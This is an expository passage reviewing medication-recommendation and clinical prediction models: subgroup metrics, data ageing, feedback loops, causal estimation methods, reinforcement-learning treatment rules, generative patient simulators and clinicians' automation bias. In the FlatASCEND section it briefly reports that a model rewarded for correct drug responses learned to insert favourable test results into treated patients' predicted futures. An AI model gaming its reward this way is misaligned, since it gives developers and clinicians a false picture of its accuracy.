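Comparing a model's accuracy across groups is the usual check, but it can mislead. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, a 2026 study of two opioid prediction models, found higher AUCs for Black patients than for White patients. The Black patients included more people at very high or very low risk, who are easy to rank. When the researchers selected White patients with a similar mix of risk levels, the AUCs were about the same. A high AUC for a group therefore doesn't show that the model serves it well. In the statin example, a model could match each group's prescriptions perfectly and still carry the undertreatment forward.

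Another option is a separate model for each group. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* reports a test of this for predicting whether patients responded to antidepressants. Among African American patients, a model fitted to them explained 30% of the variation in response to nortriptyline, compared with 9% for the general model. The separate models were slightly better for three other drugs, but the general model was better for the remaining ten. Separate models learn from fewer patients, which probably explains why they often did worse. The researchers now use them only for the four drugs where they helped.

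### Rare conditions

A model has few examples to learn from when a disease is rare. In *Leave No Patient Behind*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) divided MIMIC patients into five equal groups by their rarest diagnosis code. Existing drug recommenders were less accurate for the groups with rarer codes. These patients had more diagnoses and took more drugs, including less common ones, which also made their prescriptions harder to predict. The grouping is crude, because one unusually specific code puts a patient with ordinary heart disease in a rare group.

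RAREMed is a transformer trained on two tasks before it learns to predict drugs. In one, it predicts whether a list of diagnoses and a list of procedures belong to the same patient. In the other, it compresses a patient's codes into a short summary and reconstructs them from it, so the summary has to retain the rare ones too. On MIMIC-IV, these tasks raised the Jaccard score from 0.441 to 0.452 for the rarest group and from 0.472 to 0.477 for the most common one, which narrowed the gap from 0.031 to 0.025.

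Showing the network patients with rare codes more often during training is simpler than RAREMed, but it performed worse overall and less evenly across groups. Both methods only make better use of the few prescriptions for rare diseases in the data, and neither adds evidence about how to treat those diseases.

RAREMed uses no earlier visits, yet it scored higher than models that do. Zhao and colleagues tested those models twice, once treating each visit as a separate patient and once using the patient's history. The table gives the Jaccard scores.

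| Model | MIMIC-III, no history | MIMIC-III, with history | MIMIC-IV, no history | MIMIC-IV, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMENet | 0.5210 | 0.5205 | 0.4401 | 0.4462 |
| SafeDrug | 0.5255 | 0.5232 | 0.4560 | 0.4566 |
| MoleRec | 0.5303 | 0.5293 | 0.4502 | 0.4576 |
| COGNet | 0.5109 | 0.5177 | 0.4313 | 0.4518 |
| MICRON | 0.5119 | 0.5188 | 0.4495 | 0.4555 |
| RAREMed | 0.5414 | not used | 0.4625 | not used |

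With histories, GAMENet, SafeDrug and MoleRec scored 0.0005 to 0.0023 lower on MIMIC-III, a difference that chance in training could easily produce. All three scored higher with histories on MIMIC-IV. These models gained little from histories, but the results don't show that histories do harm. EviDrug, which learned from far more patients, benefited more clearly.

### How quickly old records lose value

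Prescribing changes as new drugs, trials and guidelines appear. American regulators first approved dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug, for heart failure in 2020, so a model trained on earlier records would have almost no examples of doctors prescribing it for heart failure to patients like Mrs Hale.

Researchers measured this ageing by training an order recommender like OrderRex on different parts of a teaching hospital's records from 2009 to 2012 and testing how well it predicted admission orders in 2013.

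| Source of the suggestions | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of records from 2012 | 0.91 | 27% | 52% |
| Twelve months of records from 2009 | 0.88 | 22% | 43% |
| The hospital's hand-written order sets | 0.81 | 16% | 35% |

One recent month was worth more than a whole year of older records, although even the old records beat the hand-written order sets. Using all four years was no better than using 2012 alone unless the researchers gave older records less weight. The best results came from halving a record's weight about every four months:

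weight = 0.5^(age in months ÷ 4)

A one-year-old record then counts for one-eighth as much as a new one, and a four-year-old record for 1/4,096. This remedy works poorly for patients with rare conditions, because all past records together weigh about as much as six months of new ones. A disease the hospital sees twice a year therefore contributes the equivalent of about one patient.

The four-month figure comes from one hospital more than a decade ago, and treatment may change at a different speed elsewhere. *Consideration for Assessing Data/Models/Tools Expiration Supporting Drug Development and Clinical Decision Making* (2025) discusses in general terms when data and models become too old to use, but doesn't measure how fast orders change. Many tests of medication recommenders, including Zhao and colleagues', can't detect ageing because they split the patients at random instead of by year.

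### When a model's advice enters the record

After a hospital starts using a model, its new records partly reflect the model's advice. In the two-drug hospital, a model that imitates past prescribing recommends A for severe cases and B for mild ones. Without the model, 200 patients in each group would have received the other drug. If doctors accept the advice for half of them, the new records will show 100 more patients in each group on the recommended drug.

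| Patients | Agreement with the model, before | Agreement, after | Deaths, before | Deaths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 90% | 320 | 310 |
| Mild | 80% | 90% | 74 | 77 |

The model's measured accuracy rises by the same amount in both groups, but deaths fall in one and rise in the other. If the developers retrain the model on the new records, it will estimate a probability of 0.90 for B in mild cases instead of 0.80. The new records also contain only 100 mild patients treated with A, half as many as before, which makes it harder to discover that A is the better drug.

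A hospital could record which orders followed the model's suggestions and leave them out of retraining. But doctors probably accept its advice more often for some patients than for others, so this would remove a larger share of those patients' orders. Doctors who have used the model for a year may also prescribe differently than they did before, even when it is switched off.

### Harmful predictions that stay accurate

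The same problem affects models that predict outcomes such as death. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To spare patients unnecessary side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

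In an invented example, a hospital has 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing ones. Until now it has given all of them radiotherapy, which does not help the slow group live longer.

| Tumour growth | Model's predicted six-month survival | Survival when everyone is treated | Survival when the hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 60% | 60% (treated) |
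| Fast | 40% | 40% | 20% (untreated) |

The policy causes 100 more deaths within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

A change in AUC can be good or bad, depending on how the hospital treated patients before it used the model. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possibilities for a simple setting, in which the earlier policy was to treat everyone or no one and the model adds one yes-or-no feature.

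| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers a common use, such as giving statins to people at high risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, fewer of them have heart attacks, and the model's AUC falls because using the model helped them. A hospital might then withdraw a useful model. In simulations, the AUC also rose under some harmful policies when treatment effects were moderate, sometimes by more than 0.1.

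Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks, would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicts 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after release has made no difference to outcomes, so it was useless for the treatment decision. Either the hospital treated patients as before, or it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. Poor calibration after release can therefore mean that the model helped patients or harmed them.

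They recommend measuring patients' outcomes instead, ideally in a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns some clinicians access to the model. Comparing outcomes before and after release is easier, but other changes in care at the same time can distort the result. A trial also provides records from clinicians whom the model's advice has not directly affected, and developers could use these for retraining. However, the trial's result applies to the version tested, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave open how developers should plan safe updates after release.

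## Can treatment effects be estimated from health records?

A randomised trial, such as the one van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, can show whether a model helps patients. But nobody can run a trial for every drug, dose and order of treatments, so researchers also try to estimate treatment effects from health records. The method can be simple for a single decision. In the two-drug example, comparing patients of equal severity was enough to show that A was better. But most patients get a series of treatments, and each one changes the information doctors use to choose the next.

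### A test result between two prescriptions

Suppose doctors decide at each of two clinic visits whether to prescribe torsemide to patients with heart failure. Before the second decision they measure BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. A high result makes them more likely to prescribe torsemide, but torsemide from the first visit makes a high result less likely. Epidemiologists call this time-varying confounding, in which the last treatment influences a measurement that influences both the next treatment and the outcome.

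In an invented example, doctors prescribe torsemide to 1,000 of 2,000 patients at the first visit, for reasons unrelated to their health. At the second visit, BNP is high in 200 of the treated patients and 500 of the untreated ones. Doctors then prescribe torsemide to 80% of patients with a high result and 20% of those with a normal one. The table leaves out the 1,180 patients whose treatment changed between visits.

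| Torsemide | BNP at second visit | Patients | Back in hospital within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both visits | High | 160 | 64 (40%) |
| Both visits | Normal | 160 | 16 (10%) |
| Neither visit | High | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Neither visit | Normal | 400 | 80 (20%) |

Directly comparing patients who took torsemide twice with those who never took it makes the drug look almost useless, because doctors mostly kept prescribing it to patients who were doing badly. Of the patients who took it twice, 80 ÷ 320 = 25% returned to hospital, compared with 140 ÷ 500 = 28% of those who never took it.

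Comparing only patients with the same BNP result gives a larger benefit, 20 percentage points for a high result and 10 for a normal one, or 13.5 on average across all 2,000 patients. This average is still too small because it ignores the patients whose BNP was normal only as a result of taking torsemide after the first visit.

### The g-formula

The g-formula gets the right answer by following the order of events. For a plan that gives treatment a₁ at the first visit and a₂ at the second, it computes

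risk = sum over test results l of P(l | a₁) × P(return to hospital | a₁, l, a₂)

The first factor is how often each test result follows the first treatment, and the other is the risk after that result if the patient gets the second treatment. For the two plans this gives

- torsemide at both visits: 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.16
- torsemide at neither visit: 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.40

Torsemide prevents 24 returns to hospital per 100 patients, eight times the estimate from the obvious comparison. The formula does not include the probability that doctors prescribe torsemide after a given result, which is what a medication recommender learns.

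With hundreds of measurements and many visits, the sum has too many terms to calculate directly. In Monte Carlo g-computation, researchers instead fit models for the test results and the outcome, then simulate many patients under each treatment plan.

### Weighting by the probability of treatment

Inverse-probability weighting estimates the same effect by weighting patients. Each patient's weight is 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received, so patients who got a treatment that was unlikely for them count for more.

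Patients with a high BNP had an 80% chance of torsemide at the second visit, so each one who took it gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Those with a normal result had a 20% chance, so each one who took it gets a weight of 5. After weighting, the 160 treated patients with a high result count as 200 people and the 160 with a normal result count as 800, the same mix as among everyone who took torsemide at the first visit. The weighted risk is (64 × 1.25 + 16 × 5) ÷ 1,000 = 16%. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 40%. The first visit needs no correction because doctors' choices at that visit did not depend on patients' health.

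A model that predicts prescriptions can supply the treatment probabilities needed for inverse probability weighting. But near-perfect prediction would be a problem, because the few patients whose treatment was very unlikely given their records would get enormous weights. The weights also multiply across visits, so a patient who got a treatment with a 20% probability five times in a row would count as 5⁵ = 3,125 people.

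### What both methods assume

Both methods give the true effect only under three assumptions.

- **No unmeasured confounding.** At each visit, the record contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. If doctors also prescribed torsemide because a patient looked breathless, and nobody wrote that down, the estimate is wrong.
- **Positivity.** Every kind of patient had a real chance of each option. Feng and colleagues give the example of a protocol under which a creatinine level above 3.0 always triggers dialysis. The records then contain no untreated patients above that level. If doctors had given torsemide to everyone with a high BNP, the 60% in the table would be unknown.
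- **Consistency.** The treatment in the record is the same as the treatment in the plan. An order for torsemide that the patient never collected breaks this assumption.

Researchers can check positivity by looking at which patients received which treatments, but they can't check for unmeasured confounding this way because the records don't contain the confounders. Positivity is harder to satisfy for long treatment sequences. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 different plans, and most will have few or no patients.

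### Neural versions

Recurrent marginal structural networks (RMSN), which Lim and colleagues introduced in 2018, automate the weighting. Some of the networks estimate the probability of each treatment from the patient's history. Another predicts the outcome, and its training multiplies each patient's error by the patient's weight.

The counterfactual recurrent network (CRN), from Bica and colleagues in 2020, is trained without weights so that its hidden state predicts the outcome well but the next treatment badly. Patients who got torsemide and patients who did not should then have similar hidden states, which makes their outcomes comparable. But a measurement like BNP predicts both the prescription and the outcome, so removing it from the hidden state can make the outcome forecast worse.

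The Causal Transformer (Melnychuk and colleagues, 2022) is designed to achieve the same balance but uses transformers instead of a recurrent network. All three designs handle long, complicated histories better than counting can, but they depend on the same assumptions as the invented example.

### Scores on simulated tumours

Researchers mostly test these networks on simulated patients because health records don't show what would have happened under another treatment. The usual simulator models how a tumour changes each day under chemotherapy and radiotherapy, and can rerun the same patient under any treatment plan.

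*Beyond Low Error* (Zmysłowski, Turner and Dubrawski, 2026) used it to test thirteen published models. In their training data, larger tumours were much more likely to be treated. The models then had to predict tumour volume five days ahead, under plans that either gave a single dose or decided each treatment on each day by coin flip. The table gives the error as a percentage of the volume at which a simulated patient dies. The "ERM" versions of CRN and the Causal Transformer drop the balancing step.

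| Method | Single-dose plans | Random plans |
|---|---|---|
| MGN, built to match the simulator | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Repeat the last observed volume | 5.1 | 12.7 |
| Causal Transformer, ERM | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Causal Transformer | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| CRN, ERM | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| CRN | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| Average volume in the training data | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| RMSN | 20.1 | 25.4 |

With single-dose plans, using the last volume as the prediction was more accurate than ten of the thirteen published models, although this method ignores treatment. The choice of plan accounted for only 5.5% of the variation in outcomes in that test, compared with 21.5% for random plans. The balancing step, meant to remove confounding, did not lower the error for either network, though the results varied a lot between runs.

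Random plans are a better test, but the average error still hides poor predictions for small tumours, because the largest tenth of tumours produced 84% to 94% of the squared error. For the smaller half of tumours, twelve of the thirteen models predicted the differences between plans less accurately than a rule that assumes no difference. MGN, which Zmysłowski and colleagues designed, did better at every size, but they built it around known properties of the simulator, and nobody knows the equations that govern a real patient.

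The simulator also guarantees that the hardest assumption holds, because treatment depends only on chance and the tumour's recorded size. A good score therefore shows that a network can handle confounding by recorded variables.

### EHRFlow

Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent example, EHRFlow, in *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records*. EHRFlow treats a patient's condition as a point that moves continuously between visits, and forecasts future diagnosis codes by following that movement forward. The researchers tested the forecasts on the records of more than a million real patients.

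EHRFlow's estimates of treatment effects were tested only on simulated data. A program called Synthea generated the same population twice, once with blood pressure drugs and once without, so the true effect was known to be a 20.48 mmHg drop in systolic pressure. EHRFlow's estimates were off by between 0.07 and 2.07 mmHg, or at most about 10%.

This is much easier than estimating treatment effects from hospital records. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues switched off prescriptions for a whole simulated population, so no patient went untreated because a doctor had judged them healthy enough. They call the experiment a controlled proof of concept and say it is not evidence that the method can estimate effects from observational data.

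### Copying the design of a trial

In target trial emulation, researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, specifying who is eligible, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts, which outcome to measure and how long to follow patients. They then find patients in the records who fit the protocol, and use matching or weighting in place of random assignment.

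For Mrs Hale's atrial fibrillation, an emulation might compare people who started apixaban with people who started warfarin, counting strokes from the day of the first prescription. If researchers count from that day but include in the apixaban group only people who took the drug for at least six months, nobody in that group can have died in the first six months. This error, called immortal time bias, makes the drug look better than it is.

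*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Swedish researchers emulated IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. They got hazard ratios for death of 0.96 to 0.97, consistent with the trial. Conventional analyses with errors in timing reversed the association.

### How often emulations match trials

Wang, Tang and colleagues collected 106 pairs from 49 studies, each consisting of a trial and an emulation of it. In 62 pairs, the emulation followed the trial's design closely, for example by using a similar comparison drug and an outcome that the records capture reliably.

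| Measure of agreement | All 106 pairs | 62 closer emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Difference within the range expected from chance | 79% | 87% |
| Emulation's estimate inside the trial's 95% confidence interval | 69% | 79% |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 50% | 58% |
| Correlation between the two estimates | 0.58 | 0.83 |

The first measure makes agreement easy to reach, especially when the studies are imprecise. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* divides the difference between the estimates by their combined standard error and counts any result between −1.96 and 1.96 as agreement. Suppose a trial finds a hazard ratio of 0.82 and the emulation finds 1.11, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. The result is about −1.7, which counts as agreement even though one study suggests that the drug helps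 and the other that it harms.

Earlier evidence came largely from RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that emulated 32 trials in American insurance claims. The correlation between the emulations' results and the trials' results was 0.82, or 0.93 for the 16 closest emulations. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, the project chose trials that looked feasible to copy with claims data, so its results probably show the method near its best. Emulating cancer trials has been harder. *Target trial emulation in oncology* found that only 9 of 21 emulations matched the trial on both the estimate and its statistical significance, and that researchers could reproduce only 40% of the trials' eligibility criteria.

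All the emulations that Wang, Tang and colleagues reviewed were done after the trial's results were known, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol. Some researchers may have adjusted an analysis that didn't match those results, or left it unpublished.

The evidence is also thin for the kind of data that medication recommenders use. Only 11 of the 106 pairs relied on medical records or similar routine data, only two concerned intensive care, and agreement tended to be worse when treatment started in hospital. The review classes just ten pairs as using g-methods, which handle time-varying confounding. Emulation therefore has a respectable record on questions such as whether to prescribe apixaban or warfarin, but there is much less evidence that it works for a sequence of decisions on a ward.

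### The AI Clinician

Some researchers go further and use records to learn a treatment rule, which prescribes an action for every situation. The best-known attempt concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust both every few hours as the patient's condition changes, which creates time-varying confounding.

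Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced such a rule in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The data came from the records of 96,000 American intensive-care patients, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. The system groups patients into states by their measurements. It uses MIMIC-III to estimate how patients in each state fared after each treatment, on a scale from −100 to +100 that reflects survival to 90 days. If death scores −100 and survival +100, an average of 60 corresponds to about 80% survival. The system then finds the treatment with the highest expected score in each state, taking later treatments into account.

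Komorowski and colleagues report that the AI Clinician's treatment choices had, on average, a reliably higher value than those of human clinicians. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doctors gave the doses the AI Clinician would have chosen.

Differences in how sick the patients were could also explain that last result. Doctors who gave much more than the rule advised may have been treating patients who were sicker than their measurements showed. Doctors who gave much less may have been treating people who were already dying. Patients treated roughly as the rule advised would then do best whether or not the rule had any merit.

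### Thirty-one records out of a thousand

Comparing a treatment rule with doctors' decisions requires off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how patients would have fared if they had been treated according to the rule. The simplest approach is to find patients whose doctors happened to do what the rule would have recommended, and weight them to represent all patients.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records, each with five decisions, and the rule matches the doctors on each decision with probability one half. The share that fits throughout is

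(1/2)⁵ = 1/32

so about 31 of the 1,000 records carry the whole estimate. If 80% of those 31 patients survived, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 94%. A rule that saved five lives in every hundred would be lost in that range.

Adding records helps little when each patient's care involves many decisions. Among 96,000 records, about 3,000 would match a rule on all five decisions. With 20 decisions, which a few days in intensive care can easily require, the expected number of matches is 0.09. A rule that agreed with the doctors 90% of the time would match 590 of the original 1,000 records over five decisions and give a far more precise estimate, but it would change only one decision in ten.

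Methods that follow patients from state to state, instead of requiring a complete match with the treatment rule being evaluated, get more information from the same records. However, their estimates depend on how well the states describe the patient. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, warns that the standard estimators may be unreliable in medicine when the rule differs a lot from what doctors do. These estimators also require a good estimate of how likely each of the doctors' choices was.

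### A rule that never treats anyone

*Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that in the sepsis literature, a "zero-drug" policy, which never treats anyone, sometimes also scores well compared with current practice under the same evaluation methods that researchers used to justify learned rules.

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 patients with sepsis never get a vasopressor, and 15 of them (5%) die. The other 700 get one, and 210 (30%) die. Only the records of the 300 untreated patients, the mildest cases, fit a policy of never giving vasopressors. Unless the state captures severity well, that policy appears to cut mortality from 22.5%, the overall rate, to 5%. If a method can rate this policy above doctors' decisions, its high ratings of other policies are weak evidence for them.

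*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined the problem of judging such treatment rules from old records. Its co-authors included Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's developers. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, 2019) questioned the system directly and complained that machine-learning research in medicine faced relatively little oversight. In a 2019 follow-up, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the developers maintained that they had shown how reinforcement learning could make useful recommendations from intensive-care data.

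### When to start vasopressin

A 2025 study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), applied reinforcement learning to the narrower question of when doctors should add vasopressin for a patient already on norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Narrowing the question helps because it involves only one drug, and doctors vary widely in when they start it, which gives the variation that positivity requires.

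OVISS reported lower mortality with its rule. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, calls the benefit "above expectations" and urges caution. In randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), so the drugs may prevent a few deaths or none.

The two findings can both be true if vasopressin's effect depends on when it is started. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes VASST, a trial that randomised 778 patients with septic shock. Vasopressin did not improve survival overall, but among patients who needed less norepinephrine, 90-day mortality was 35.8% with it and 46.1% without. A rule that starts the drug early could make use of this difference. But subgroup results often fail to replicate, and the OVISS result could also come from doctors starting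 vasopressin late in patients who were already deteriorating. Only a trial that assigns the rule at random can distinguish between these explanations.

### The case for simulating treatments

Comet's developers left "what if" questions to future work, but other researchers have begun to use generative event models to answer them. They copy a patient's record, add a drug order to one copy, simulate the patient's future from each and compare the results. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TWICE* that this is a form of Monte Carlo g-computation, so it needs the same assumptions as g-computation. However, the model handles thousands of event types at once and can be used for new questions without retraining.

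Some results are encouraging. In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) trained a model called HealthFormer on data from more than 15,000 research volunteers, who had planned visits and measurements ranging from blood tests to sleep recordings. They compared its simulated treatment effects with 41 results from published trials. The direction of the effect matched the trial's in all 41 cases, and the size fell within the trial's confidence interval in 30.

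HealthFormer's estimates were sometimes far off. It predicted that rosuvastatin lowers LDL cholesterol by 25%, but the trial found 46%. It predicted that ramipril lowers systolic blood pressure by 10%, but the trial found 2.4%. HealthFormer got the direction of every effect right, but the treatments Lutsker and colleagues describe all have well-established effects, so a model that predicted that any treatment would improve its target would also do well.

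Lutsker and colleagues also predicted how 200 people in a nutrition trial would change over six months. When the model received only data from before the trial, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.39 with the real changes. The correlation rose to 0.64 when the model also received glucose readings, diet logs and test results from the six months. The relevant figure for choosing a treatment at the start is 0.39. The researchers don't present HealthFormer as a causal model.

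*Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) is more optimistic. The study changed details such as age, kidney function and a marker of inflammation in the records of COVID-19 patients, and found that the simulated outcomes moved as expected. It suggests that the method can extend to any disease without changes to the model. But age isn't a treatment, and any good forecaster would predict more deaths among older patients, so that result doesn't show that the model can estimate a drug's effects.

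### Insulin that raises glucose

Tests against known drug effects give more reason for scepticism. In *FlatASCEND*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained a model on MIMIC-IV and simulated ten drug effects with 500 patients each. Four matched the direction that pharmacology predicts. For example, warfarin slowed clotting and steroids raised glucose. Four were wrong, including insulin raising glucose. Doctors give insulin to people whose glucose is high, and the model had learned that association.

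Sainsbury and colleagues count the remaining two as correct, but one of them is that vasopressors increased deaths by 6.9 percentage points, which they attribute to doctors giving the drugs to sicker patients. This finding describes the records correctly but is misleading for deciding whether to give vasopressors.

They also tried to correct such errors on a separate diabetes dataset by rewarding the model when its predictions responded correctly to drugs. All three associations that had been right became wrong, because the model had learned to insert favourable test results into the predicted futures of treated patients.

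### Right and opposite treatments

TWICE provides the most careful test so far. Lyu and colleagues trained it on data from 127,332 intensive-care patients in Massachusetts and specified in advance what effect each drug should have. They included side effects, an inert drug and treatments that should make the problem worse. The table shows how much an order changed the probability of an event, in percentage points.

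| Situation | Order | Event | Expected | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | Insulin | Low glucose within 6 hours | Up | +3.1 |
| Start of ventilation | Dexmedetomidine (sedative) | Slow heart rate within 6 hours | Up | +3.3 |
| High potassium | Insulin | Potassium below 5.5 within 4 hours | Up | +1.8 |
| High potassium | Potassium chloride | Potassium below 5.5 within 4 hours | Down | +1.3 |
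| Low blood pressure | Norepinephrine | Adequate pressure within 1 hour | Up | −1.4 |

The forecast side effects were correct, and pantoprazole, a stomach drug that should not affect any of these measurements within hours, barely changed the forecasts. But giving potassium to a patient who already had too much seemed to lower their potassium level almost as well as the correct treatment did. Norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, seemed to make recovery less likely.

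Lyu and colleagues' explanation fits both halves of the table. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so a link between the order and a side effect mostly reflects what the drug does. But they order norepinephrine because blood pressure is low and not recovering, so in the records the order is a sign that the patient is doing poorly.

Simpler methods did no better. A set of decision trees that estimated the same effects made much larger errors for norepinephrine and insulin, 14.7 and 11.0 points in the wrong direction. Weighting gave a result in the same direction, with a very wide interval because both choices were plausible in only 113 stays. This suggests that the errors come more from the records than from the type of model.

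Lyu and colleagues also compared TWICE with two trials. In ROSE, a drug that paralyses the muscles did not change mortality in patients with severe lung failure, and TWICE also predicted no clear change. In RECOVERY, dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients by about a third (rate ratio 0.64), but TWICE predicted 0.95. No single order moved its predicted mortality by more than 2.5 points, so its agreement with ROSE may only mean that it predicts little effect for any order.

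### What a simulated comparison can be used for

A model that forecasts well can still simulate treatments poorly. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) treat forecasting, simulating an intervention, comparing alternatives and planning care as separate abilities, each needing its own evidence. Of the 300 sources in their review, only 14 were empirical studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model, and most work in the field was retrospective, narrow or preclinical. They warn that better generators also make it easier to produce simulated futures that look plausible but are wrong.

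AI-generated patients can distort the results of a real trial. *Evaluating virtual-control-augmented trials for reproducing treatment effect from original RCTs* (2025) added them to the control groups of two trials. The estimated treatment effect could be twice as large as the real one, and in some cases it changed sign. The added patients also made the result look more certain, although they provided no new information about anyone.

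For now, the most defensible use of these models is to suggest questions for a trial or a careful emulation of one. Lyu and colleagues want to add clinical notes, which record some of the reasons behind an order, and to anchor the models to trials and known pharmacology. They propose that other developers also write the opposite treatment into a patient's record and check that the model then predicts a worse outcome.

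## What happens when clinicians see a model's suggestions?

Developers usually respond to concerns that a model will recommend the wrong drug by saying that a clinician will review every suggestion and reject the bad ones. Researchers can test this claim by showing clinicians incorrect advice and counting how many follow it.

The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because the system gave no prompt). Mrs Hale's doctor would make an error of commission by ordering metformin at a model's suggestion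 when her kidneys are failing, and an error of omission by not noticing that the model had left out the apixaban she needs.

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. A hospital that trains its staff to distrust a model will have less automation bias, but it will also benefit less when the model is right.

### OrderRex on simulated patients

*OrderRex clinical user testing* (Kumar, Aikens and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised test of OrderRex, Stanford's order recommender. Forty-three physicians each treated five simulated patients in a copy of their hospital's ordering software. OrderRex displayed suggestions in three of the five cases, chosen at random.

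The patients got better or worse depending on the orders. One with unstable atrial fibrillation, for example, recovered if given an electric shock to the heart but deteriorated if given metoprolol, a common drug for that condition. A panel of four physicians graded each order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate). The table gives medians.

| Outcome per case | Without OrderRex | With OrderRex |
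|---|---|---|
| Score per order | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Number of orders | 15 | 16 |
| Mouse clicks | 56 | 49 |
| Minutes | 5.7 | 6.35 |

After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, Kumar and colleagues found that the average score was 0.11 points lower with OrderRex (confidence interval: 0.41 lower to 0.20 higher), so quality was about the same. Physicians placed about 9% more orders with OrderRex, which would raise costs across a whole hospital. They used its suggestions in 127 of the 129 cases where they could.

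The trial shows that physicians will use a recommender trained on hospital orders, but it included no deliberate errors to test whether they would catch its mistakes. The cases were also common emergencies, and every physician ordered the electric shock for the patient with atrial fibrillation. The four graders had designed the cases, and one had helped build OrderRex.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

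In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients in 17 online scenarios. The clinicians decided alone in five scenarios. In the other 12 they saw a recommendation that was presented as coming from a machine-learning model but was written by the researchers. Eight of the recommendations were the top choice of five experts, and four were deliberately poor, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

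A clinician scored 1 for choosing a drug that the experts rated best, 0.5 for a fair choice and 0 for a poor one.

| Recommendation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |

Wrong advice lowered the score by 0.058. Correct advice raised it by only 0.027, a difference small enough to be chance. Across all 12 scenarios with advice, clinicians averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they scored without it. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 8 ÷ 12 = 0.667. The clinicians therefore ignored most of the good advice and followed some of the bad. They were about equally confident in all three conditions, so their confidence did not indicate when the advice had misled them.

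We can use these numbers to estimate how often a model could be wrong before it did more harm than good. If a share w of its recommendations is wrong, the average change in score is

0.027 × (1 − w) − 0.058 × w

which is zero when w is about 0.32. With one wrong recommendation in ten, the gain would be 0.019, which is small for a model that is right 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that clinicians would respond in the same way to a more reliable model, and they might trust it more.

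The experiment differs from clinical practice in several ways. Jacobs and colleagues recruited clinicians through social media and reused five patients with new names and ages. They labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so participants could not learn how far to trust any one model. The low score without advice suggests that many practising clinicians disagree with the experts about the best drug.

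### Doses in intensive care

The experiment in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) used a real system, the AI Clinician. Two of the system's developers, Komorowski and Faisal, took part in the study.

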